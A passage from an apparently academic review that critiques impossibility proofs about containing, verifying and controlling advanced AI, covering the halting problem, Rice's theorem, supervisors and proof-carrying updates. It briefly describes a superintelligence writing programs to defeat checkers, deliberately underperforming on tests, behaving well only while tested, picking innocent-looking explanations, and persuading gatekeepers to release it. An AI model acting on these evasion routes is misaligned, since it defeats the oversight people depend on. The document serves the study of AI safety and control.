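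Franco and Gershenson conclude that an agent inherits the halting problem of the tools it uses. This is true of some questions about the agent, such as whether it will ever finish, but it need not be true of questions about harm. Consider an interpreter, a program that runs other programs one instruction at a time:

```
Interpret(P, X):
    load P and X into private memory
    repeat until P stops:
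        read P's next instruction
        if it acts on the outside world, skip it
        otherwise, carry it out in private memory
    light the lamp
```

The interpreter satisfies every part of Assumption 2. It can run any program P on any input X, so it is a universal machine. Its language contains HarmHumans(), though the interpreter never uses it. It also acts on the outside world by lighting a lamp. If lighting the lamp is harmless, the interpreter is harmless on every input, because none of its other lines affects anything outside its own memory.

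Suppose we give it the Goldbach program. The interpreter searches through the even numbers. If it finds a counterexample, it reads the instruction to open the safe, skips it, and lights the lamp. If there is no counterexample, it searches forever. Nobody can know which will happen until somebody settles Goldbach's conjecture, but we already know the safe will stay shut.

So no algorithm can decide for every input whether the lamp will ever light, but it is trivial to decide whether the interpreter will do harm, because it never does any. For this program, Harm can return FALSE every time without running anything, and Control can allow every run. This is strict containment of a universal machine, and it contradicts the paper's claim that a solution to the harming problem must simulate the program it is judging.

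The proof itself depends on simulation being harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that running T in HaltHarm hurts nobody because T is isolated, and that Harm could simulate a dangerous program without affecting the world. If an arbitrary program can run safely in isolation for the purposes of the proof, it can also run safely in the interpreter.

Franco and Gershenson prove something close to this. They change the relay's last step so that it passes q as data to an approved interpreter instead of requesting q directly. By their definition, the new agent is safe on every input, because it requests only approved tools. They treat this as a loophole, since the dangerous program may still run inside the interpreter. It is a loophole only if the interpreter passes q's commands on to the outside world, as an ordinary one with access to files and a network would, instead of skipping them.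 Pérez-Acle notes that an interpreter can do either at every instruction.

Even a single lamp can convey useful information. If it lit up during the Goldbach search, mathematicians would learn that Goldbach's conjecture is false. Yampolskiy similarly suggested in 2012 that a confined AI be limited to yes-or-no answers.

Most people would want more than this from a superintelligence, and the example doesn't cover that case. If the interpreter printed text, the text could persuade someone to do harm. Fox cites five role-playing experiments from around 2002 in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and another person played the gatekeeper. In three of them, Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out. Franco and Gershenson go further and compare the human reader to an interpreter that receives a dangerous program as data. They say this makes it impossible to verify that a chatbot's output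 is safe. The comparison is inexact because people don't carry out whatever they read. Some people can evidently be persuaded, but how often is a question for psychology.

The interpreter and the relay together show that a universal machine may or may not be containable, depending on whether the results of its open-ended computation control anything dangerous. In a machine that designs medicines or manages a power grid, they would. The safety of such a machine depends on the details of its design, so it cannot be determined from the theorem alone.

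### Whether anyone could recognise a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that we might not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine displays superintelligence. They loosely describe the theorem as covering "any non-trivial property", but it covers only properties of what a machine computes. (CSER's reply contains the same slip.) This doesn't affect their own examples, such as whether a machine accepts exactly one input, which are all properties of that kind. It does matter for superintelligence, which may also depend on how the machine works.

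Fox made this objection in 2024 and set out the conditions precisely. He calls any collection of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if it is a behavioural property, and otherwise it is syntactic. Fox's results then divide the cases as follows:

- If a trait is semantic, and some machines have it and others lack it, it is undecidable. This is Rice's theorem in Fox's terms.
- If a trait includes every machine that computes a certain function, and only finitely many of its members have an equivalent that lacks the trait, it is also undecidable. A finite number of exceptions cannot rescue decidability, because a program could store them in a list.
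- Other syntactic traits may be decidable, like a limit on the number of states, or undecidable. Halting on every input and having an even number of states is undecidable, because anyone who could decide it could decide halting on every input, by adding an unused state where necessary.

Any trait that sets a limit on running time is syntactic, provided that some machine has it, because we can add pointless loops to that machine until it exceeds the limit, without changing its answers. Fox conjectures that intelligence is such a trait. He argues that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, however good the answers. He is more confident about superintelligence, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must also beat them at very fast chess. If he is right, Rice's theorem does not show that superintelligence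 is undecidable.

A definition with time limits can even make superintelligence decidable. Suppose we call a machine superintelligent if it beats the best human results on ten thousand set tasks, each with a deadline. We can then decide whether any given program qualifies by running it on each task until the deadline. This definition is cruder than Bostrom's, but his also compares machines with people, who only attempt finitely many tasks. A superintelligence could escape detection by deliberately doing badly on the tests, but that problem with testing is unrelated to Rice's theorem.

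Fox's objection is less effective against the claim about containment. He grants that if "contained" means never producing a harmful output, as he reads Alfonseca and colleagues, then containment is semantic and undecidable. He then proposes that a contained machine must also not leak dangerous information while it works. Two machines might compute the same function, but if only one writes a secret on its tape and erases it before answering, an observer could learn the secret from that machine. Under this definition containment is syntactic, and Fox concludes that whether it is decidable remains an open question.

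But the proof about HaltHarm reduces the halting problem to the harming problem without using Rice's theorem. We can adapt it to Fox's definition by replacing HarmHumans() with an instruction to write a secret on the tape. As long as running T leaks nothing, the new program is contained exactly when T never halts, so no algorithm can decide this kind of containment either. Deadlines do not generally help. Suppose a program simulates T for as many steps as its input has symbols, then runs for far longer if T has halted. If the deadline grows suitably with the length of the input, the program meets it on every input exactly when T never halts.

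Gumbau Mezquita disagrees with Fox and holds that safety concerns only what a system does, not how its code is written. This is too simple if "what a system does" means only its outputs, because a program that tells a car to brake ten minutes too late may give the same output as one that does so in time. But direct reductions also cover traits such as timing, so the dispute matters less for containment than either Fox or Gumbau Mezquita suggests.

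Fox's results imply that no method can check arbitrary machines against requirements that concern only the function they compute, however those requirements are combined. Adding a requirement about how the machine is built can make checking possible, as it did for loop-free programs with no forbidden commands. Fox agrees with CSER that people don't have to judge arbitrary machines, since they decide what goes into the ones they build. But he worries that today's AI systems are so opaque that they might as well have come from outer space.

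### Error rates and practical safety

The published paper is more modest than its title. In the 2016 version, Alfonseca and colleagues write that containment is impossible in principle; in the 2021 version, they write this of "total containment". They also added a passage on approximate solutions. People make progress on other undecidable problems, such as checking source code, by accepting methods that sometimes fail. In the best case, Alfonseca and colleagues write, we would have to live with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

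The theorem shows that any guard that always gives an answer must misjudge some programs. But a sound guard never approves a harmful program, so its only mistakes are blocking harmless ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues also observe that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody has proved that opening an application on a smartphone will not start a nuclear war, but people are confident that it won't. The researchers doubt that the same "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, and admit that "computability theory cannot answer this question".

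They have good reason to doubt this. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the theoretical limit rarely mattered, and that the hard cases came from programs designed to defeat the checker. Smartphone applications are seldom designed that way, but a superintelligence that wanted to escape might write such programs deliberately. It could well get past a guard that relies on most programs being harmless. If the guard is sound, defines harm correctly and runs on hardware that works as intended, the superintelligence could only get more of its own harmless programs blocked.

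## Wider claims that no advanced AI can be verified or controlled

Besides containing an AI, developers try to keep it safe by verifying that it will behave well, aligning it (giving it goals that agree with people's), and keeping the power to direct and correct it. Several researchers argue that these aims are impossible too. Some of their arguments apply Rice's theorem to a new property, while others use little from computability theory beyond its vocabulary.

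### Who checks the checker

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that nobody can verify anything with complete certainty. He uses "verifier" for anyone or anything that checks a proof step by step, such as a mathematician, the mathematical community or a program. Verifiers make mistakes, and he cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. Each verifier therefore needs another verifier to check it, without end. In practice the chain stops, typically at a single human whom nobody knows how to verify. A verifier that checks itself doesn't solve the problem, because a fault in it could make it report that it has none.

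Yampolskiy extends the argument to software and then to AI. An AI can act as a verifier, and no verifier can be fully verified, so he concludes that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

This is an informal argument. Yampolskiy mentions Rice's theorem only in a list of further obstacles, although a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), calls unverifiability a corollary of it. Rice's theorem is different from the endless regress of verifiers. It applies even to checkers that run perfectly, but it leaves open whether someone can check a given program. The regress affects every program, including one that prints "Good morning." and stops, but it adds only a doubt about whether the checking went well, which applies equally to Pythagoras' theorem. Yampolskiy accepts this, and remarks that his argument is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but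 probably is".

The doubt can be very small. If three independent checkers each miss a given error one time in a thousand, all three miss it one time in a billion. Real checkers are less independent, since they may share a faulty specification or the same hardware. But a program that checks proofs can be short enough for many people to read, even when the proofs are too long for anyone to read. Yampolskiy himself expects the assurance we get from probabilistic verification to be limited only by the resources we are willing to spend on it.

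He also suggests that capability and control trade off against each other. He quotes the computer scientist Gerwin Klein in support, who said that nobody can verify the safety of a system with truly unexpected behaviour, because "you just don't know what it will do". But verifying safety only requires knowing what a system will *not* do. The interpreter described earlier is provably harmless, even though nobody can predict in every case whether it will light its lamp.

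### Four kinds of control and the order to disobey

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks whether people can stay safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
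- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy offers something like a proof only for explicit control. Suppose we order the AI to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it is disobeying us, and if it disobeys, it is not doing what we said either. So there is at least one order it cannot follow, and explicit control is never complete. He compares this order to Gödel's unprovable sentence.

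The reasoning is valid, but it is about a defective order and has nothing to do with AI. A soldier or a butler could not follow the order either. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that the proof applies equally to controlling humans, even oneself, and say it holds "under degenerate conditions". The proof doesn't use Rice's theorem or any other fact about programs. A car that replies "I can't do that" to "Disobey!" will still stop when a passenger tells it to. Designers could also avoid the paradox by excluding orders that refer to their own execution.

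Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is a philosophical objection to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people they wanted to be. Yampolskiy answers that the AI would then serve a later, improved version of humanity, whose values people today might find unacceptable, such as the view that nobody should have children. This is a reasonable worry about the proposal, but he then generalises it, arguing that an adviser with exactly our values would not be very useful and that one with different values would take control away from us. The first claim is wrong because an adviser can share our values and know more than we do, like a doctor who wants just what her patient wants but is useful because she has studied medicine.

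He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the other two. A graph in the paper shows control falling and autonomy rising as capability grows, but the curves illustrate his view, not data. He accepts that a system at some point on the curves could "still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk", but denies that complete control can be combined with complete safety.

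Yampolskiy also draws on other fields, including control theory, where Conant and Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence, since they cannot model one. However, he and Brcic point out in their survey that the theorem covers only optimal regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

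Yampolskiy also complains that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. That is fair, but the lack of a proof does not show that the problem is unsolvable. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that people who call safe AI impossible are making a claim about every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy gives a modest counterexample himself, a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe that he describes as "fully controllable, explainable and safe". His claim concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself. He is right that a solution for the hardest case would also cover the easier ones, but the reverse does not hold, and he leaves the easier cases for future work.

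### Which of the results are theorems

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists more than forty impossibility results that bear on AI and sorts them into five classes:

- *Deduction* covers limits on what anyone can prove or decide. The theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice belong here.
- *Indistinguishability* covers cases in which different causes produce the same data. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved, for example, that a person's behaviour does not reveal her preferences without further assumptions, because different preferences combined with different ways of planning can lead to the same actions.
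- *Induction* covers the difficulty of generalising from limited experience. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods do equally well when we average over every possible problem.
- *Trade-offs* cover sets of desirable properties that cannot all hold at once. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting rules is the best-known example.
- *Intractability* covers problems that someone could solve in principle but not with the resources available.

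Only the first class comes mainly from computability theory. Results in the other classes also depend on their premises. For instance, the no-free-lunch theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, but the survey notes that some methods do better than others once the problems have more structure.

The survey also records which results its authors consider proven. Their verdicts on the broadest claims about advanced AI are mixed.

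| Claim | Verdict in the survey | Comment in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can contain it | Proven | Follows from undecidability |
| Nobody can verify it | Proven | Follows from Rice's theorem |
| Nobody can control it | Proven, but not rigorously | Holds under degenerate conditions |
| Nobody can predict exactly what it will do | Proven, but not rigorously | Leaves "superhuman" undefined |
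| Nobody can explain all its decisions both accurately and comprehensibly | Not proven | Treats an explanation as a proof |
| Nobody can interrupt it | Not proven | Holds only under limited assumptions |

The two entries marked as fully proven are theorems about methods that must work for every program, not about any particular AI.

Brcic and Yampolskiy add some results of their own, with sketches of proofs. One is about a system that must justify its decisions to people. A full record of the computation would be too complicated for them, so the explanation must leave things out, and several simplified explanations will fit the same decision. A dishonest system can pick the one that looks most innocent, and it can do this better the more it knows about its audience. This argument applies more directly to real AI than most of the others, because it doesn't depend on unlimited memory or a program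 designed to contradict its checker. The same problem arises among people, and the survey gives courts and politics as examples.

The survey concludes that proofs can never guarantee safety with 100% certainty, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". It gives two reasons why proofs can't provide certainty. The first is the limits of deduction, which don't stop anyone from proving that a particular program meets its specification. The second reason is better: nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. A proof about software applies to the world only if its assumptions about the world are true, and this would still be the case if the halting problem were decidable.

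### From incompleteness to uncontrollable behaviour

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, claim to prove that misalignment is inevitable. They start from Gödel's theorem:

1. An AI with general intelligence must be a universal machine. A system limited to something like Presburger's arithmetic would be predictable but too weak.
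2. A universal AI that works within a formal system F will meet statements that are true but that F does not prove.
3. It must then fall back on heuristics or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable outcomes.
4. Any constraint on the AI creates a larger formal system, which is incomplete too. So no finite series of controls can guarantee alignment.

The third step fails. A program could spend one hour looking for a proof in F of a given statement, open a valve if it finds one, and otherwise keep the valve shut. For the many statements that F does not prove, the program keeps the valve shut, exactly as its designer intended. Incompleteness is not necessary for unpredictability either. A program that opens the valve whenever a Geiger counter clicks is unpredictable, although it needs no arithmetic. How the limits of a formal system affect a machine's behavior depends on the machine's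 design.

The fourth step has a similar gap. Limiting what an AI can do doesn't require a theory that settles every question the AI might consider, as the harmless interpreter showed.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also give a reduction from the halting problem. They imagine an AI agent that simulates a Turing machine M. The agent's outputs settle to a constant value if M halts and keep changing if it doesn't. An algorithm that could tell whether any given agent of this kind settles could therefore solve the halting problem. The reduction is correct, but it only adds another undecidable property to the many already known from Rice's theorem and similar reductions. They extend the result to real systems with the phrase "by extension, any LLM AI agent", which would make the question undecidable for every agent built on a language model. But the proof is about a family of agents, each with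 a Turing machine built into it, and doesn't show that the question is undecidable for any one agent.

An agent could also settle on a harmful answer, or vary its harmless answers forever, so settling down is different from being aligned. The paper then infers that steering an AI is impossible "for exactly the same reason". But anyone could steer the imagined agent by adding an instruction to stop the simulation after a thousand steps and give a fixed answer from then on. The paper even concludes that the same proof ensures that humans can steer, alone or with the help of other AIs, to counteract harmful behaviour.

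In a supplement to *Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, the version of their paper that PNAS Nexus published in April 2026, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues again infer unpredictable outcomes from unprovable statements. King's College London, the senior author's university, puts the conclusion more mildly in its summary, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*. There it describes perfect, guaranteed alignment as impossible because a general AI will explore behaviours that nobody predicted or planned for. Even this doesn't follow, since unpredicted behaviour can still serve the intended goal. Chess programs, for example, regularly find moves that help win the game and that their programmers would not have predicted. Gumbau Mezquita cites the published paper with approval for the idea that a formal framework may be unable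 to determine which decision is safe. In such cases, a cautious designer could have the AI do nothing or ask a person, provided that waiting is itself safe.

### Competing AIs as a substitute for alignment

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider alignment impossible, so they propose a population of competing AIs with different goals, in which no single system can dominate. They call this agentic neurodivergence and argue that the probability of all the AIs becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows.

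This is true if the AIs fail independently. If each of ten AIs has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65% and rises with every AI added. The first number is the relevant one only if the harmless AIs can restrain a harmful one, which the calculation doesn't address. Independence is also doubtful, since the paper itself suggests that similarities between language models may come from shared biases in their training data.

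Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested the idea by having language models debate ethical questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". In one group, commercial models including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok debated with a human who tried to provoke them. In the other, open models debated with two models instructed to provoke them by arguing subversively. The researchers measured changes of opinion with an index that combined the meaning, complexity and emotional tone of each comment.

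The commercial models mostly kept to their positions, while the open models shifted more often. The commercial models' comments fell into at most five clusters of meaning, compared with more than twelve for the open models. The researchers interpret this diversity as a source of resilience. But the two groups faced different provocateurs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the models. More importantly, the experiment measured how much the conversation varied, and no AI had to stop another from doing harm. If anything, the results are evidence of partial control, since the researchers attribute the commercial models' steadiness to their developers' safeguards.

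The proposal doesn't depend on the impossibility proof. Someone who thinks alignment is difficult but possible might also want several independent systems in case one fails.

### Whether safety survives an update

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about self-modification is more precise. He represents self-modification by an update rule U, which takes the text of any program x and returns the text of its successor, U(x). Let P be a safety property that depends only on what a program computes. His theorem concerns the question of whether an update leaves the program's status unchanged:

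x has P ⇔ U(x) has P.

No algorithm can answer this question for every x if the rule meets three conditions. First, programs that compute the same thing must have successors that compute the same thing. Second, a program that never produces any output must lack P both before and after the update. Third, at least one program must have P before the update and lose it afterwards.

The first condition implies that whether an update preserves a program's status is a behavioural property of the program. The other two imply that some programs have this property and others lack it, so Rice's theorem makes it undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita presents the result as Rice's theorem "applied one level up", so the result doesn't add a new source of undecidability.

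He then makes the stronger claim that even when we know a program is safe, no algorithm can tell whether its successor will be. This does not follow from the theorem, which also counts an unsafe program that stays unsafe as unchanged. In his example, a program has P if it answers on every input, and the update makes it answer only on input 0. Every program with P loses it, so if we know that a program has P, we can correctly predict that its successor won't. The question is undecidable only when we don't know whether the original program has P.

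For some other rules, the stronger conclusion is true. One such rule makes the successor do on each input n what the old program did on n + 1. Let P be the property of giving an answer on input 0. Some programs answer immediately on input 0 but, on input 1, run an arbitrary Turing machine M before answering. Such a program has P, but its successor has P exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can predict for every M whether the successor will have P.

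Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. But a robot could keep learning new recipes indefinitely while a separate, unchangeable circuit limits the force of its arm. If the circuit works whatever the rest of the robot does, the limit will hold after every update. Similarly, he concedes that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

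A designer can also accept any update that comes with a proof that the new version is safe. A checker that the AI cannot alter installs the update only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is mechanical and always finishes. If the first version is safe and the proof system proves only true statements about safety, every later version will be safe too, even though nobody knows in advance what those versions will be. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the AI will have to give up some improvements for lack of a proof.

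Gumbau Mezquita calls this approach proof-carrying code. He objects that it may rule out legitimate actions and cause delays, and that checking one version after another never certifies that safety will persist. The first two are real drawbacks. The third objection is weak, because if the checker must approve each version before it runs, no unapproved version ever runs. Elsewhere he accepts that people can in principle verify one fixed, finite system at a given time, and that an AI acts without a certificate only if it starts running before the check is complete. The remaining obstacle is that finding or checking the proofs may take too many resources to be practical.

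### Supervisors that need supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI supervise another only shifts the problem to the supervisor. To audit a general AI fully, the supervisor must also be a general AI, so it needs its own supervisor, and the top supervisor in any finite hierarchy has none. He presents this as a formal version of Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers.

His theorem assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself, under an update rule like the one described above. He argues that a supervisor must be a universal machine, but he gives no comparable argument that it must rewrite itself. Developers can leave a supervisor unchanged while it is in use. It could still make mistakes, but the theorem would not apply to it. A supervisor that only checks proofs supplied by the AI also need not be able to work out everything the AI might do.

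He also maintains that any weaker supervisor must have a blind spot. This is correct for supervisors that judge a system only by testing it. Suppose that in round *t* the supervisor tests the inputs from 0 to *t*. A series of programs can then pass every round while remaining unsafe, if the version for round *t* behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all the others. Gumbau Mezquita proves that the same construction works against any scheme that checks the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs in each round and approves whatever behaves correctly on them.

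A supervisor that can prove things about the code isn't limited in this way. Testing can also give more assurance than the construction suggests if the AI cannot tell which inputs the supervisor will choose. A system that fails on one case in a thousand has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests chosen at random. That may be good enough for a translation program, but not if a single failure would be catastrophic, or if the AI can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The warning about testing is Gumbau Mezquita's most practical one for present systems, whose code is mostly unreadable numbers.

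### Certainty about every system

The standard in all these arguments is certainty about an unrestricted class of systems. Designers can avoid the undecidability results by building only systems they know how to check, and users may accept a small chance of error. Yampolskiy argues against both responses.

He defends the demand for certainty by saying that where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yet a 1% chance of extinction is better than a 50% chance, even if both are unacceptable. His point is stronger for risks that recur, because small yearly chances of a catastrophe accumulate, as do the small risks of repeated rewrites. This is a good argument for reducing the risk much further, but it doesn't show that the risk must be zero.

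Yampolskiy expects that as technology advances, people will eventually have to deal with the unrestricted class, the hardest case, however carefully they handle the easier ones. He also quotes an argument that even a perfectly verified AI would not solve the problem for the whole world, because someone could copy the program, remove its safeguards and distribute the result, or build a different AI without safeguards. This difficulty is serious, but it would remain even if a program could decide every question about every other program, because it depends on who can obtain and alter such systems and whether anyone can stop them.

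## The theorem that an accurate and trusted system must fall short of humans

Most of the arguments so far conclude either that machines cannot become intelligent enough or that nobody can make them safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) connect the two in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, where they prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and as good at reasoning as humans all at once. They posted the proof in September 2025 and published it at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing. The theorem holds under their definitions of these terms, which are much stricter than the everyday meanings.

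### What the three words mean

An AI system, in their sense, receives an instance of some task and either answers it or abstains by saying "don't know".

- The system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. On every instance it either answers correctly or abstains. If it behaves randomly, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people *trust* the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, on tests or on both, and it may be mistaken.
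- The system is *human-level* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance of solving it too, however small.

Accuracy resembles soundness in a checker, and being human-level resembles completeness, except that the system only has to solve what humans can provably solve. As with checkers, either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin counts as human-level at them, because it has some chance of getting each one right.

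Panigrahy and Sharan called accuracy "safety" in the preprint. The new name is better because a system could help someone build a weapon without making a false claim.

### A program built from the system's own verdicts

Their main example is program verification. The system, A, reads a program and has to say whether it is "well-behaved", which means that it stops on every input. A may answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". From A we can build a program G, whose input is another program P and a text T:

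```
G(P, T):
    if T is not a possible record of A examining P, return 0
    if T ends with "well-behaved" and P accepts (P, T) as input:
        return P(P, T) + 1
    otherwise, return 0
```

The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that A is accurate. Then G stops on every input. It can check a finite record against A's code in a finite time. It runs P only if the record shows A calling P well-behaved, and since A is accurate, that run stops too.
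2. Suppose that A could call G well-behaved, and let T be a record of A doing so. Given itself and T as input, G has to return G(G, T) + 1. If this run stopped, its output would be one more than itself, so it never stops. A has therefore made a false claim.
3. So an accurate A never calls G well-behaved. It cannot call G "not well-behaved" either, because by step 1 that would be false. It has to say "don't know" or give no answer.
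4. A person who assumes that A is accurate can follow step 1 and conclude that G is well-behaved.

The person has solved an instance that A cannot solve, so A is not human-level.

G uses records instead of calling A directly because A might run forever on some programs, and then G might never stop. Using records also covers the case where A behaves randomly. If A had one chance in a billion of approving G, there would be a possible record of that run, and step 2 would apply to it.

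### What trust adds

Step 1 proves only that *if* A is accurate, then G always stops. Accuracy makes it true that G always stops, but a person can conclude this only with some reason to believe that A is accurate, which trust in A provides.

A can prove the same conditional statement. But if its designers had it assume its own accuracy and act on the result, it would call G well-behaved. That recorded verdict would make G run forever, so the assumption would make itself false. A person can safely draw the conclusion because G depends on A's verdicts, not hers.

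This difference has little to do with being human, because for any given G, another machine can do what the human does. We could write a program, B, that copies A's answers except that it calls G well-behaved. If A is accurate, B is accurate too, and it solves the instance that A could not. Panigrahy and Sharan consider this improvement and reply that the new system has a troublesome program of its own. They are right, so patching never produces a system that meets all three definitions.

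A could also reply, "If I am accurate, this program always stops." That is true, and it gives a user who trusts A all the information she needs. The only reason it doesn't count as a solution is that it isn't one of the three answers the task allows.

Whether the person has a proof is also debatable. Someone who assumes Goldbach's conjecture can deduce that a program searching for a counterexample will never find one, but we would not say that she has proved it. Similarly, the person's conclusion about G is only as secure as her belief that A is accurate. She may have a real proof if A is simple. For example, if A approves only loop-free programs built from steps that always finish, and otherwise answers "don't know", its accuracy is obvious, so she can prove that G stops. But such a simple system is not a candidate for human-level reasoning. Trust in a large trained model would have to come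 mostly from experience, and no record of past answers can establish that the model will never be wrong, because there are infinitely many programs it could be asked about.

The definition of trust allows an unproved assumption, which has an odd consequence. Suppose an accurate system is human-level and nobody trusts it. If one person starts assuming that it is accurate, it stops being human-level, although the system itself has not changed.

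### Planning, searching and harmful programs

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to other tasks, using simpler programs that run A on themselves. One such program stops if A answers that the program will not halt, and otherwise loops forever. An accurate A can never give that answer, so the program loops, and a person who trusts A can work this out.

This also gives a planning problem. The states are the program's successive configurations, each move carries out one step, and the goal is a configuration in which the program has halted. A trusting person can prove that no sequence of moves reaches the goal, while A has to output "don't know". If A always finishes its own computations, a reverse version also holds, in which a plan exists but A cannot report that it does.

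Another version concerns finite problems, to which undecidability does not apply. The task is to decide whether one point in a network can be reached from another. For any deterministic, accurate system A and any size T, there is a network of about that size in which the target is unreachable, but A must answer "don't know" if it runs for less than about T steps. A person who trusts A to be accurate can prove in a few lines that the target is unreachable. The network represents a program that stops as soon as A answers that the program will not stop within T steps. If A gives this answer early, the program stops within T steps and A is wrong. If A takes longer than T steps, the program can no longer stop in time, so A can truthfully give this answer.

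The published paper adds a general result covering any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, including the property of never entering certain "harmful" states. The construction is essentially the program d from the discussion of checkers, which does harm if the checker approves it and otherwise stops harmlessly. The new part is that a person who trusts the checker can tell that d is harmless. The proof requires that A always gives an answer and that running A does not itself produce the behaviour in question.

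### Allowing some errors

People seldom expect a system to be right every time, so Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a weaker standard. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it has probability p of answering "halts", the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same applies to "does not halt". Here p is the fraction of times the system would give that answer if asked repeatedly, not a confidence it reports.

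The troublesome program asks A about itself repeatedly. It compares how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads.

- If A says "halts" more than half the time, the program notices this with a probability of at least 99% and loops forever.
- If A says "halts" less than half the time, the program notices this with the same probability and stops.
- If A says "halts" exactly half the time, the comparison seldom ends, so the program stops with a probability of at most 10%.

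In each case, A is not calibrated if it ever says "halts". A calibrated system therefore never says it, and the program then halts with at least 99% probability. The paper concludes that A must always abstain, although the definition would also let A answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time. Answering this way would not help A solve the instance.

The tolerance of 0.25 applies to every program separately. A system that is right about all but one program in a million, and confidently wrong about that one, is not calibrated in this sense, so the theorem does not rule it out. A human who trusts A only to be right 999,999 times in a million also cannot use that trust to prove that G stops, because G might be the exception.

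### The premise that Lucas lacked

The Lucas–Penrose argument requires a human to know that the machine is consistent, and its critics deny that she could. Panigrahy and Sharan make the corresponding premise, that the system is assumed to be accurate, an explicit condition of their theorem. This repairs the logic but weakens the conclusion. Lucas wanted to show that no machine equals a human mind, but the theorem allows a machine to be both accurate and human-level as long as nobody assumes it is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every possible AI.

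The machine Gödel described to Wang, whose correctness people could not prove, would be of this kind. Someone who believes the mind is a machine can therefore accept the theorem and add that nobody is entitled to assume such a machine is never wrong.

### The same construction for a person

Panigrahy and Sharan require only that A be a program, so the construction also applies to people if programs can simulate them. Suppose that a program reproduces every verdict that a mathematician called Ann would ever give about whether programs are well-behaved, and that we build G from it. If Ann never makes a false claim, she cannot call G well-behaved. A colleague who assumes that Ann is never wrong can give a short proof that G is well-behaved, so Ann is not a human-level reasoner by the paper's definition.

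This is less paradoxical than it sounds. Other people can assert something that Ann cannot, as with Whiteley's sentence about Lucas, but that does not make them more intelligent. Ann might not know that the program simulates her. If she assumed that it was accurate, she would approve G, and her verdict would be false.

In practice, people avoid the problem because they are not accurate in the required sense. The paper acknowledges that human reasoning is prone to error and does not aim to prove humans superior. But this makes the comparison uneven, because the machine must never make a false claim about any program, while the humans it is compared with need only produce correct proofs in particular cases and may be wrong elsewhere.

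### How often it would matter

Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs that call the AI system may become plausible as systems become more general. Programs that call AI models are already common, but the difficult ones are unusual because each calls the system for a verdict on itself and then does something that would make that verdict false.

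Such programs need not be much longer than the system they defeat. Pérez-Acle, who cites the theorem without disputing it, uses a similar trick to show that every sound checker fails to approve some safe program only slightly longer than itself. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code was 938 to 949 characters. Anyone can therefore write such a program deliberately. By contrast, in a test of all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language, sound methods determined whether 98.2% were safe and made no mistakes. Those programs are far simpler than anything people would need an advanced AI to check, so the percentage is weak evidence about real software.

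A single failure disqualifies a system under the definition of human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan defend this with an analogy to chess, arguing that a system would lack some part of human cognition if it struggled with positions that most players could solve. They mention that many advanced chess engines misjudge certain positions that human experts find relatively easy. Yet we still call these engines superhuman at chess. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows similar gaps, so a system could meet it by designing better medicines and proving deeper theorems than any person, even while saying "don't know" about G.

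## How systems can be made checkable or stopped in time

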